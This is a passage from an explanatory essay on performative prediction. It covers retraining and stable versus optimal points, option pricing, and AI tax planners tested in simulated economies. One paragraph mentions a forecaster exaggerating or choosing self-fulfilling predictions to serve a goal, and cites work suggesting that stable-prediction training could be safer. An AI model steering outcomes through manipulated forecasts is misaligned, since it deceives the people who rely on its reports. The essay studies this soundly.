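| First retraining | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Second retraining | 9 | 2.25 | 10.1 | 6.75 |
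| Third retraining | 7.5 | 1.875 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After many rounds | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Counting the trader's own effect | 12 − 2q | 1.5 | 9 | 9 |

Retraining settles at a size of 2, the stable point. Expected and actual profit agree there, so the trader sees no sign of a mistake in the data. Yet a size of 1.5 earns a higher profit, 9. The first retraining happens to land on that size, but the trader then sees an edge of 9, which makes a larger trade look better, so the second retraining moves away from it.

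Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning, which improves the fit to current conditions, from steering, which changes the conditions. If the trader cuts the trade from 2 to 1.5 and the edge stays at 8, the profit falls from 8 to 7.5. But the smaller trade raises the edge to 9, which adds 1.5 to the profit. Retraining holds the edge fixed, so it includes only the loss of 0.5.

Steering just means trading less for a trader, but it can mean exaggerating for a forecaster. Suppose a website displays a video more prominently when it predicts that a visitor will watch. A prediction of 50 per cent leads to a 70 per cent chance of watching, and every further 10 points in the prediction add 2 points to that chance. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, which is exactly right. A formula from Perdomo and colleagues gives an optimal prediction of 83 per cent, although the visitor then watches only 77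 per cent of the time. The exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable, and the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) therefore favours stable predictions when the aim is to get honest information. It suggests that an AI model trained to find such predictions could be safer, because it would not choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to serve a goal. A trader seeking profit has no similar reason to prefer the stable size.

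### When retraining settles

Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to a change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition for this, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state as

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data. When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

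In the trading example, γ is 4, β is 1 and ε is 2, so each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable size. If the edge were 12 − 6q, ε would be 6 and the distance would grow by half each round. Starting from a size of 3, the trader's next positions would be 1.5 short, 5.25 long and 4.875 short. A trader who couldn't sell short would alternate between 3 and 0. This market has a stable size of 1.2, but retraining never reaches it.

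Traders who would each succeed alone can fail when they trade in the same market. Suppose two identical traders face an edge of 12 minus twice their combined size, and both retrain every evening. Each picks a size of 3, which reduces the edge to zero, so both stop trading. The edge then returns to 12, and both pick 3 again.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the stable and optimal points cannot be far apart if the reaction is weak. Their upper bound on the distance is loose. In the first version of the example, with sizes between 0 and 3, the bound is 3, but the true gap is 0.5.

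### What it costs to find the optimum

To find the optimal size, the trader has to know how the edge changes with size. One more unit of trading adds

edge + q × (slope of the edge) − 4q

The slope is −2 in the original example. At a size of 2, the three terms are 8, −4 and −8, which add up to −4, so the trader should reduce the size. Retraining leaves out the middle term, −4, so the sum becomes zero and the size looks right. The slope cannot be estimated from past data if the trader always used the same size.

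The trader can estimate how the edge changes with size by varying the size at random. Sizes of 1 and 2 produce average edges of 10 and 8, so the true slope is −2. But if the measured edge varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20, the trader needs about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, before the true slope is twice the standard error of its estimate. Even then, the trader knows only that the slope probably lies between 0 and −4.

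A wider gap between the sizes makes the experiment faster. Comparing a size of 3 with not trading at all, while still recording the edge on paper, gives the same precision in about 178 days. But both choices earn nothing, whereas sizes of 1 and 2 each earn 8 a day, the same as the stable size. The faster experiment would therefore forgo about 1,420 in profit to find an improvement worth 1 a day, and recovering that profit would take almost six years.

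The trader could shorten the cautious experiment by running it on many shares at once. With 100 similar shares whose chance movements were unrelated, 16 days would be enough. A government that changes a national tax rate once a year gets 16 observations in 16 years, by which time the economy may have changed for other reasons. It could try different rates in different regions, but people might move their income between regions. They might also respond differently to a rate they expect to lapse than to a permanent one, as with Lucas's tax credit.

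A trader who knows something about the reaction beforehand needs fewer trials. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses all the data from each trial, not only the profit. Suppose the trader tries a size of 2, sees an edge of 8, and knows that a larger size never improves the edge. Then no size above 2 can earn more than 8. If the trader also knows that the edge changes by at most 3 per unit of size, sizes below 0.8 cannot earn more than 8 either. One trial has narrowed the search to sizes between 0.8 and 2. This result is only as reliable as the limit of 3, which the method does not supply.

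Without such knowledge, small experiments can lead the wrong way. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the loss, once it includes the model's own effect, can be non-convex even when the ordinary loss is convex and repeated retraining would settle. A search that only takes improving steps may then stop at a poor setting.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares two ways to search for the stable point: updating the deployed model after every observation, and collecting more data between updates. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but requires more data in total. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, frequent updates work well when the world reacts weakly to the model, and waiting works better when it reacts strongly.

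### Reactions with memory

The basic theory assumes that the data respond immediately and completely, which is not true when competitors need weeks to notice a strategy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Brown and colleagues (2022) let the reaction build up over time and proved that retraining still settles under a modified condition. They also report that Ray and colleagues (2022) studied how to search for the optimum when past effects fade over time.

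Slow market reactions can help retraining settle. Suppose the trader retrains daily and the edge moves only halfway each day towards its eventual level. In the market with the steeper reaction, where sizes previously swung ever more widely, they run 3, 0.75, 1.31 and 1.17, and settle at 1.2. A trader who moved only halfway to the new size at each retraining would get the same effect in a market that reacted at once.

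The same delay makes short experiments misleading. If a trader in the original market increases their size from 1 to 2, the edge falls from 10 to 9 on the first day and eventually to 8. A trader who measured only the first day would conclude that the slope is −1 instead of −2, and would trade too much. Each trial has to last until the reaction is nearly complete, which could take months if competitors must first work out what the trader is doing.

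Reinforcement learning accounts for the later consequences of actions. A program that sells shares learns that each sale uses up some of the waiting bids. But reinforcement learning normally assumes that the rules connecting actions to consequences stay the same whichever policy (complete rule for acting) the program adopts. In performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues proposed in 2023, both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next depend on the policy. For example, market makers who learn how the program sells might lower their bids whenever it is likely to be active.

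Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy if the environment is not too sensitive to changes in the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that all earlier extensions of this work, including one with several competing programs, looked for stable policies, which are generally not optimal. It seeks the optimal policy instead. Research on stability has continued, for example in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

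### Sudden and changing reactions

Most of these results require small changes in the model to have small effects. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the objection that assuming smooth reactions misrepresents social life, so the 1954 theorem rarely applies. There is some reason to take this seriously in markets, because competitors may ignore a strategy completely until it is large enough to notice.

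Suppose the edge is 12 for sizes below 2.5 but only 4 for sizes of 2.5 or more, because other traders then detect the strategy. Experiments with sizes of 1 and 2 show no reaction, so the trader concludes that the backtest was right, moves to 3 and loses 6 a day. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 3 indefinitely, because no size is stable. The best choice is a size just below 2.5, which earns almost 17.5 a day, but the trader can find the threshold only by crossing it or by understanding how detection works.

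In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that forecasters don't need people to react smoothly to forecasts if they may choose forecasts at random. For example, if an event happens whenever the published probability is below 50 per cent and never otherwise, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent will be right on average, because the event will happen half the time. Perdomo proved that efficient methods can find forecasts that pass much more demanding checks of this kind, however abruptly people react.

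This answers Morgenstern's objection in a limited sense, since each forecast in the example still misses by about half. Perdomo himself showed that a forecast can pass every such check, explain none of the variation in outcomes, and have the largest error of any available forecast once its own effect on outcomes is included.

Perdomo and colleagues' original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. An outside change breaks this assumption, and so do competitors who remember an earlier deployment. The researchers tested their theory on real credit records, but they made up the rule for how borrowers react. Their simulation could therefore check the mathematics but not whether real reactions are weak, smooth or constant.

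### A formula that changed option prices

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a formula for what an option should cost, given the share's price, its volatility, the interest rate and the terms of the contract. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has argued that traders' use of the formula made it more accurate.

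According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), Black and Scholes found that their option-pricing formula only roughly matched prices in the small New York options market, and early prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were further from it. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders, who used them to sell options that were expensive by the formula's standard and buy cheap ones on the same share. This pushed prices towards the formula's. The market also came to resemble the formula's assumptions, which included no trading costs and unlimited borrowing. Trading costs fell, and regulators let market makers borrow the whole cost of a hedge if it was close to the one the formula prescribed. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, which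 MacKenzie wrote with Yuval Millo, concludes that the theory succeeded because of these changes and not because it described a pattern that already existed.

The timing alone can't prove this. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, concedes that prices might have moved towards the formula for other reasons. New technology was making trading cheaper anyway, and a young exchange could have become more orderly as it grew. But the price sheets provide a specific mechanism that explains well why options on the same share came into line with one another.

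The formula's fit to market prices later got worse, which MacKenzie uses to answer the objection that the formula was correct all along and traders took a few years to learn it. If the formula holds, the volatility needed to reproduce an option's market price should be the same for all options on a share that expire on the same date. After the crash of October 1987, these volatilities began to differ systematically, and MacKenzie reports that the gap was too large to explain fully as a correction for the formula's neglect of crashes. This is good evidence that the formula was not permanently correct, but it doesn't rule out that the formula suited the calmer market of the late 1970s, regardless of whether traders were using it.

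MacKenzie does not claim that just any formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had mistakenly doubled the calculated price of every option, people who bought at those prices would have kept losing money, and others would have traded against them until the formula fell out of use. A pricing model can last only if its users don't steadily lose money by relying on it, which leaves far fewer candidates than the fixed-point theorem alone allows.

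In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the formula was close to a stable point around 1980, because its users helped produce prices that gave them little reason to change it. By 1988 it no longer matched the market. A researcher who had carefully measured how option prices responded to the formula's use around 1980 would have wrongly predicted the response in 1988.

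## What did AI-designed tax policy achieve in simulated economies?

Governments can test few tax rates in practice, so *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) tested them in a simulation. A simulated government tried income taxes for the equivalent of about 10 million tax years on workers who learned to respond to them. In the main tests, its taxes beat a standard formula from economic theory by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the number of workers and the definition of success. An earlier experiment with human players found a smaller advantage. Later simulators have larger populations and more realistic incomes, but have not produced clearer evidence that learned taxes are better.

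### The simulated economy

In the simulation, 4 or 10 workers move around a square map collecting wood and stone. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to one another for up to 10 coins a unit, through a small version of an exchange's order book. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. Each worker tries to maximise its utility, a score that rises with its coins, by less for each extra coin, and falls with its effort.

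Workers with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, though nobody had assigned them to these jobs.

Each run lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years. At the start of every year, a program called the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, meaning the share it takes of each coin earned within that bracket. Each rate can be any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of the year, the planner collects the tax and divides the money equally among the workers. It can see what workers own, what they earned and the prices at which they traded, but not how skilled they are.

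Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two goals. The goal they call utilitarian welfare is the average utility of the workers, weighted towards the poor, so that a worker with 100 coins counts six times as much as one with 600. The other goal is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income, and equality is

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini index

N is the number of workers, and the Gini index is a common measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

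Suppose four workers have 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins. Their total is 1,000 and equality is 0.47, so the score is 467. If a tax changes these amounts to 150, 150, 200 and 400, the total falls by a tenth, but equality rises to 0.70 and the score to 633. A planner with this goal will often accept a smaller economy in exchange for a more equal one.

### Training workers and planner together

The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, which makes training unstable because the workers' best behaviour changes whenever the planner changes the tax. While the workers are still learning, they may respond poorly to a good tax, so the planner's results don't reliably show whether a tax is good. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in stages.

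1. The workers spend 50 million steps in an economy without taxes. Effort costs little at first and gradually becomes more expensive. Without this stage, beginners who work hard for little reward may learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes begin, with a cap on the rates that rises slowly.
3. Early in the taxed stage, the planner has to choose its rates largely at random, so the workers learn how to respond to many different schedules.
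4. The planner gradually becomes free to favour the schedules that score best. The taxed stage lasts a billion steps in total.

The planner failed to improve when it started optimising too soon. Even with the staged training, its score varied widely at first.

The planner is scored on how the economy performs after workers have responded to its taxes. In the terms of performative prediction, it is therefore searching for an optimal policy, not just a stable one, but the method does not guarantee that it will find the best tax schedule.

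### The rival formula

The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula depends on the elasticity of income, which is the percentage change in people's income when the share they keep of an extra coin changes by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting that share by a tenth, from 60 to 54 per cent, reduces income by about 5 per cent.

Consider a small increase in the marginal rate on incomes close to some level z. Everyone above z pays a little more, and the government can redistribute the money. But people with incomes close to z now keep less of each extra coin, so they earn less and pay less tax. At the best rate, the gain from a further increase exactly equals the loss:

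rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity, and G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above z, relative to an average of 1 for the whole population. The ratio of the income earned close to z, where the tax discourages work, to the number of people above z, who pay more but have no new reason to work less, is a. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 44 per cent. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 1, it falls to 29 per cent.

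Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 workers chose once how many hours to work, without affecting anyone else's income. The planner's schedule closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the learning method can find a known answer. In the trading economy nobody knows the best schedule, so the researchers could only compare the planner's schedule with other tax schedules.

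### Gains in the trading economy

The table shows how far the planner's taxes exceeded the Saez formula's on the map where workers could reach every area.

| Goal | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The gains were statistically significant over ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The result therefore did not depend on a lucky run, but it might not hold in a different economy. The researchers also tried four maps divided in two by water, and the planner had the highest average score on all of them. On one map, its lead over a version of the US federal income tax was not statistically significant when the goal was equality times productivity.

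The percentages for utilitarian welfare are hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. If a tax raises average utility from 100 to 108, the gain is 8 per cent. If every worker's utility were 100 points higher, nobody would behave differently, but the same tax would raise the average from 200 to 208, a gain of 4 per cent. Equality times productivity does not have this problem because it is measured in coins.

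The US schedule often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with 10 workers. In those cases, the planner's lead over the best conventional tax was smaller than its lead over the Saez formula.

With four workers, the planner's schedule was unusual in setting the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and above that range. The most skilled builder transferred 46 per cent more to the other workers than under the alternatives, and the least skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trading.

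The rival formula's tax rates fell as income rose, partly because the researchers had capped building skill, which left fewer very high incomes than in the distribution they started from. Without the cap, the formula would tend to produce rates that rise with income.

### Why the formula fell short

Using the Saez formula in a real economy requires estimating the elasticity from data. Zheng and colleagues imitated this by training workers under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income varied with the share that workers kept. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.87, but when they tried many values in the formula, a value of about 3 gave the best results.

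If a flat tax rises from 20 to 40 per cent, total income falls by 22 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and by 58 per cent with an elasticity of 3. In the earlier example, where G is 0.2 and a is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the best tax rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax leaves other people's incomes unchanged. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled builder to buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earned enough to pay that rate. The formula leaves out this loss, and an exaggerated elasticity partly compensates by lowering all the rates.

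The flat taxes may also have contributed to the mismatch. A worker who pays the same rate on all income gains nothing by shifting it between years, so the estimate of 0.87 could not include such shifting.

The planner's gains of 8 and 12 per cent are over the formula at its best elasticity. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, used an elasticity estimated by regression and reported a gain of 16 per cent in equality times productivity. The weaker benchmark probably explains part of the difference. Tuning the elasticity makes the formula harder to beat, but a real finance ministry could not do this, because it would have to try dozens of tax schedules on the public.

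The planner also had the advantage of setting seven rates separately and revising them every year, while the formula derived all its rates from a single elasticity. A direct search for the best fixed set of seven rates would have shown how much of the gain came from this flexibility.

### Moving income between years

High-income workers learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, which reduced their total tax. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It differs from tax evasion because the simulation gives workers no way to hide income.

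An invented example shows when this pays. A worker earns 320 coins over two years and pays no tax on the first 40 coins of each year. One schedule taxes income between 40 and 160 coins at 50 per cent and income above that at 10 per cent. The other schedule swaps these rates.

| Income in the two years | Tax if the rate falls from 50% to 10% | Tax if the rate rises from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 | 120 | 24 |
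| 40 and 280 | 72 | 72 |

Earning unevenly rather than evenly saves an agent 48 coins in tax if the rate falls at high incomes, and costs an extra 48 if it rises. This is consistent with the researchers finding no tax gaming under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

The planner's low rates above 160 coins made gaming profitable. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most overall. Its training score already included these losses, so training in effect favored a schedule that allowed some gaming but did well in other ways. Whether real taxpayers would game the schedule as much depends on how freely they can choose when to earn. A builder in the simulation can save up materials and build the following year, but few salaried employees can do anything similar.

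### Different maps, different taxes

Zheng and colleagues found that retraining the planner on the same map with the same goal produced similar tax schedules, but changing the map or the goal produced quite different ones. The median distance between pairs of schedules was 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 between settings. If the distance treats tax rates as fractions, these medians correspond to gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every bracket.

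On the divided maps, for example, only one half had both wood and stone. When the two most skilled builders started there, the planner taxed incomes below 84 coins more heavily than incomes between 204 and 510. It did the reverse when they started in the other half.

Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the planner adapts to each economy. The recommended tax can also depend heavily on details a government could easily get wrong. They add that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules. Such schedules are unlikely to meet Lucas's condition that people understand the policy.

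"The AI Economist" says its framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt along with the policy. It also warns that its conclusions from the trading economy "are not meant to be applied in the real world", and that the results are not ready to become policy. These statements are compatible only if the first applies only inside the simulation, where the designers chose the workers' goals and abilities.

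### The test with human players

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also tested a learned tax with human participants. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), the researchers hired more than 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to control the workers in the simulation.

The researchers simplified the game by switching off trading. They replaced the learning planner with a fixed schedule called Camelback and divided its income brackets by three. They compared the results with those under other taxes, including the one set by the Saez formula.

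With people, Camelback and the Saez tax achieved a similar balance of equality and productivity, but Camelback did better on average utility weighted towards the poor. With simulated workers, the AI planner had beaten the Saez tax by 16 per cent on equality times productivity, an advantage that did not carry over to people.

Switching off trade probably mattered, because it removed the interaction that Zheng and colleagues later gave as a main reason for the formula's poor performance. The experiment therefore could not test whether the planner's taxes handle that interaction better than the formula's when real people trade.

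MIT Technology Review reports that the tax led people in an online game to play much like the simulated workers. This suggests that one learned schedule did not break down when people faced it, but their livelihoods did not depend on the game, and they did not have years to change jobs or consult an accountant. The magazine takes the result as a sign that the AI Economist could, at least in principle, influence real economic activity, which is a broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

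The experiment also tested a finished schedule, not the method that produced it. Testing the method would require the planner to learn from people's responses, but training in simulation took the equivalent of about a million complete games, far more than anyone could run with human players.

### More households and real data

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addressed the AI Economist's tiny population and lack of real data. Its simulator handles up to 10,000 households and uses the Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard model for studying wealth inequality. Households differ in productivity, which changes unpredictably. They choose how much to work and save, but cannot borrow. A firm employs them, a financial intermediary invests their savings, and a government taxes their income, wealth and consumption.

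Saving matters for tax policy because a tax on wealth can reduce the capital available to firms and so lower everyone's wages. The AI Economist has no firms and no investment, so its planner could not account for this effect.

TaxAI's planner has less freedom in other respects. Its income tax follows a smooth curve:

tax = income − (1 − τ) × income^(1 − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

The planner chooses τ, which sets the general level of the tax, and ξ, which sets how quickly the marginal rate changes with income. The marginal rate on this curve must either rise or fall throughout, so the planner cannot reproduce the AI Economist's schedule, which peaks in the middle, even if that schedule would be best.

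Mi and colleagues used their simulator, TaxAI, to compare seven multi-agent reinforcement learning methods with two traditional economic methods, and report that the learning methods did better. The simulated households also learned to avoid tax. Mi and colleagues call TaxAI the most realistic simulator for optimal tax policy. Real data can make the simulated distribution of income and wealth resemble a country's, but the designers still chose the households' goals.

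ABIDES-Economist, released in 2024, extends the ABIDES market simulator to a whole economy. Its households, firms, central bank and government can each learn or follow fixed rules. Its developers demonstrated it by studying where households choose to work and how firms set prices. The simulator can also be used for tax experiments, but they did not test a tax policy in these demonstrations.

### Language models as taxpayers

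*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers with 100 workers played by a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker had a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data and a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and resents high taxes. The workers chose how many hours to work, and a planner using the same model proposed changes of up to 20 percentage points in each tax rate.

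The workers and the planner learn from their prompts, which contain the results of earlier choices. The language model itself is not retrained during the simulation. The planner's prompt includes the best tax schedule so far and instructions to try new rates before settling on the best one.

The planner needed to wait for the workers to adjust. It reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it waited 128 steps. Waiting longer brought no further improvement.

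In both of Karten and colleagues' tests, the Saez schedule did better than the planner's taxes. Yet they write in the abstract that the planner's taxes improve welfare relative to Saez solutions, and in their list of contributions that the planner reaches similar welfare.

The first test used the seven US tax brackets. The planner raised welfare by 93 per cent over the current US rates, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The second test used three brackets and workers who cared only about income and effort, and the Saez schedule again did better than the planner. Karten and colleagues report that the planner fell short of the Saez schedule by between 10 and 35 per cent across the two tests.

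The comparison somewhat favored the Saez schedules, because the researchers calculated them by starting from the planner's solution and looking for improvements nearby. In the seven-bracket test, they searched over a grid of tax rates instead of applying the Saez formula with a single elasticity. The result suggests that a language model can find a reasonable starting point, which a conventional search can then improve.

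The gain of 93 per cent over US rates may have little to do with work or income. In that test, the language model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfied workers lost a fixed amount of utility. The researchers set the penalty so that a tax one bracket away from a worker's preference would halve that worker's utility. For a worker they present as typical, the planner's changes removed almost the whole penalty. Much of the gain could therefore come from taxes that suited the opinions written into the prompts.

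The census data help determine how much the simulated workers can earn, but they do not show how a real teacher or entrepreneur would change their hours after a tax rise, so this problem remains. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that skills never change in their simulation, that they used only one small language model, and that they only approximated the correlations between age, occupation and other characteristics.

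The researchers also let the workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility about a third higher than the remaining worker's. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others. These results fit poorly with the researchers' statement that voting stabilises long-run outcomes.

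### Trying a policy in several simulators

The AI Economist's tax schedules changed when the map changed, so a policy learned in one simulator may not work in another. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, set out a test of this for monetary and fiscal policy, though not for tax brackets. They connected a small language model to six macroeconomic simulators of the kind central banks use. The language model observes the simulated economy, chooses an action such as a change in government spending, and is rewarded for keeping variables such as inflation and output near their targets.

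They plan to train the model in some simulators and test it in others, then on scenarios based on the Covid-19 pandemic and on past surprises from the European Central Bank. For comparison, they include a simple fixed rule and a policy of doing nothing, both starting from the same state of the economy. Doing nothing is a valuable comparison because a simulated economy may recover without help, and a planner could otherwise get the credit.

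A policy that works in six simulators is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them, such as where the wood and stone are on its map. But the simulators may share assumptions about how people respond to policy, and if those assumptions are wrong, success in all six would not reveal the error. Dubey and colleagues expect training on several models to make policies more robust, but not to remove the effects of a misspecified model.

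## Does letting simulated people adapt answer the Lucas critique?

The AI Economist's simulated workers learn to respond to each new tax, and its designers concluded that the Lucas critique does not apply to it. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) cites the critique as the reason for letting every household, firm and public authority in its simulated economy learn.

1. Lucas objected to forecasts that keep people's responses fixed when policy changes.
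2. In these simulators, people learn a new response to each policy.
3. The simulated responses are therefore a valid forecast of what people would do under a new policy.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because simulated workers can adapt perfectly and still differ from real workers in their goals, options and knowledge. In Lucas's notation, retraining shows how θ varies with λ in the simulated economy, but a government needs to know how θ varies with λ in the real one.

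### What retraining corrects

Retraining lets simulated households change their behavior when policy changes, which removes the serious error of assuming they will respond as they did before. Dwarakanath and colleagues describe a 2021 study that is open to this error, in which Hinterlang and Tänzer used reinforcement learning to find a rule for setting interest rates. The rule beat several common ones, but the simulated economy was a neural network fitted to historical US data, so it would keep producing the responses Americans had shown under past policies even under a new rule.

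Economists have long argued about whether agent-based models make the same mistake. In a traditional agent-based model, the designer writes each agent's rules by hand. If a simulated household always spends 80 per cent of its income, a temporary tax cut will raise its spending by as much as a permanent one. *The AI Economist* argues that such agents are often too rigid to respond strategically when policy changes.

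Defenders of agent-based models reply that the standard models central banks use also make restrictive assumptions. People in those models do look ahead, but Dwarakanath and colleagues object that economists usually solve the models only for small departures from a steady state. That is a good reason to distrust the standard models for large policy changes, but it isn't evidence that an agent-based model would forecast better.

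Tilbury repeats a remark by the economists John Holland and John Miller that there is only one way to be fully rational but many ways to be less rational. A designer who writes rules by hand has to choose among the many, and reinforcement learning replaces much of that choice with a search for the highest reward. Tilbury identifies four obstacles to using agent-based models for policy and judges that reinforcement learning might ease only the difficulty of choosing rules. It would not reduce the computation required or the random variation between runs, and it would not make it easier to check that a model resembles reality. That last obstacle is the closest to Lucas's concern.

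### Goals that fit the data

A simulator can reproduce real incomes exactly and still give the wrong response to a tax. Suppose each worker chooses an amount of effort, l, to maximise

(1 − t) × w × l − l^(1 + 1/e) / (1 + 1/e)

Here t is a flat tax rate, w is what the worker earns per unit of effort, and e is the elasticity of income. The best choice gives an income of

w^(1 + e) × (1 − t)^e

If the tax is 30 per cent and a worker earns 100 coins, a designer can choose any elasticity and still match that income by adjusting w. The table compares two versions that both fit today's data.

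| | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income at the present 30% tax | 100 | 100 |
| Income at a 50% tax | 92 | 71 |
| Revenue at a 50% tax | 46 | 36 |
| Tax rate that raises the most revenue | 80% | 50% |

The workers in both versions respond perfectly to every tax and differ only in how much they dislike extra effort. Incomes under a single tax rate cannot show which version is right.

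Published simulators have this weakness. *The AI Economist* chose skills and effort costs partly so that the trained workers' incomes would roughly resemble the US distribution in 2018. The census data in *The LLM Economist* have the same weakness.

Dwarakanath and colleagues instead based their households' characteristics on the economic literature. This provides some evidence about behaviour, but only under past policies. Their households also get utility directly from their savings, with a fixed weight. Real people save partly for retirement, so a generous new state pension would give them less reason to save. In the simulator, the weight on savings would stay the same unless the designer changed it.

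### Responses missing from the simulator

Workers in the AI Economist have 50 possible actions. They can move in four directions, make 44 kinds of trading offer, build a house or do nothing. None of these hides income, so however long they train, workers can't learn to evade tax by, for example, taking payment in cash, and the planner never loses revenue that way.

Suppose that, given the risk and inconvenience, real workers find it worthwhile to hide income only when the marginal tax rate is above 40 per cent. Raising the rate from 35 to 45 per cent could then make reported income collapse. In the simulation, the same increase makes people work only slightly less, because they cannot hide income. They also cannot emigrate, train for a better job or campaign against the tax.

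The designers could add hiding as a 51st action. They would then have to decide how often the tax office catches people and how much people dislike cheating, and the forecast would depend on those choices.

The workers also know more about the tax than many people do, because they see the exact rates at every step. A person who pays no tax on the first 40 coins and 50 per cent on the rest owes 20 coins on an income of 80, an average rate of 25 per cent. If they think the next coin will also be taxed at 25 per cent, rather than 50, they will work more than a simulated worker would.

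### Voting on the rules

Karten and colleagues claim that voting "mitigates the Lucas critique" in the LLM Economist because it lets the rules evolve along with the economy. The idea behind this is reasonable, since Lucas's critics had pointed out that people expect governments to change policy, and regular elections are one way to let people in a model foresee those changes.

However, the simulated workers have almost no way to act on what they foresee. A worker's income at each step is skill multiplied by hours worked, and the model has no saving or investment. A worker who is certain that taxes will fall next year gains nothing by working less now, because this does not raise next year's income. Lucas's example of firms that hurry to buy machines before a tax credit expires could not occur in this economy.

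The voting experiments did not test the claim about Lucas. That would have required forecasting people's responses to a real policy change with and without voting, and checking whether voting made the forecasts more accurate.

### More than one possible outcome

Even if a simulation gives people the correct goals and available actions, these may not determine what they will do, because one person's best choice can depend on everyone else's. Suppose 100 workers each owe 50 coins in tax. The tax office can spot everyone who hides income but only has time to pursue ten of them. A worker who hides income saves the 50 coins if not pursued, and pays the tax plus a fine of 100 coins if pursued.

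If only one worker hides income, that worker is certain to be caught and would do better by being honest. If all 100 hide, each has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and gains 35 coins on average. Hiding is better than honesty, on average, when more than 30 workers hide. Universal honesty and universal hiding are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no worker gains by changing behaviour alone.

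Reinforcement learning usually starts with random choices, so about half of the simulated workers would hide income at first. That share is above the tipping point, so all the workers would learn to hide income. A real population that had always been honest might stay honest under the same rules. The simulation would have reached a genuine equilibrium, but the wrong one for that population.

The AI Economist's tax schedules were similar across repeated training runs, but every run followed the same training plan, which could favour one of several equilibria. The simulated workers also all share one neural network and differ only in what they observe, so they may coordinate more easily than separate people would.

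Simulated workers may also stop learning before they find their best response. A researcher can check this by keeping the tax and the other workers fixed and training one new worker from scratch. If the new worker does much better, the original workers had not found their best response.

Finishing the adaptation is not necessarily more realistic, though. A household meets a new tax once, whereas the AI Economist's workers practised for far longer than a human lifetime. The LLM Economist gives its workers explicit help, and in one sample prompt a worker reads that working less reduced its utility and that it should work more.

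### Strategies fitted to their training partners

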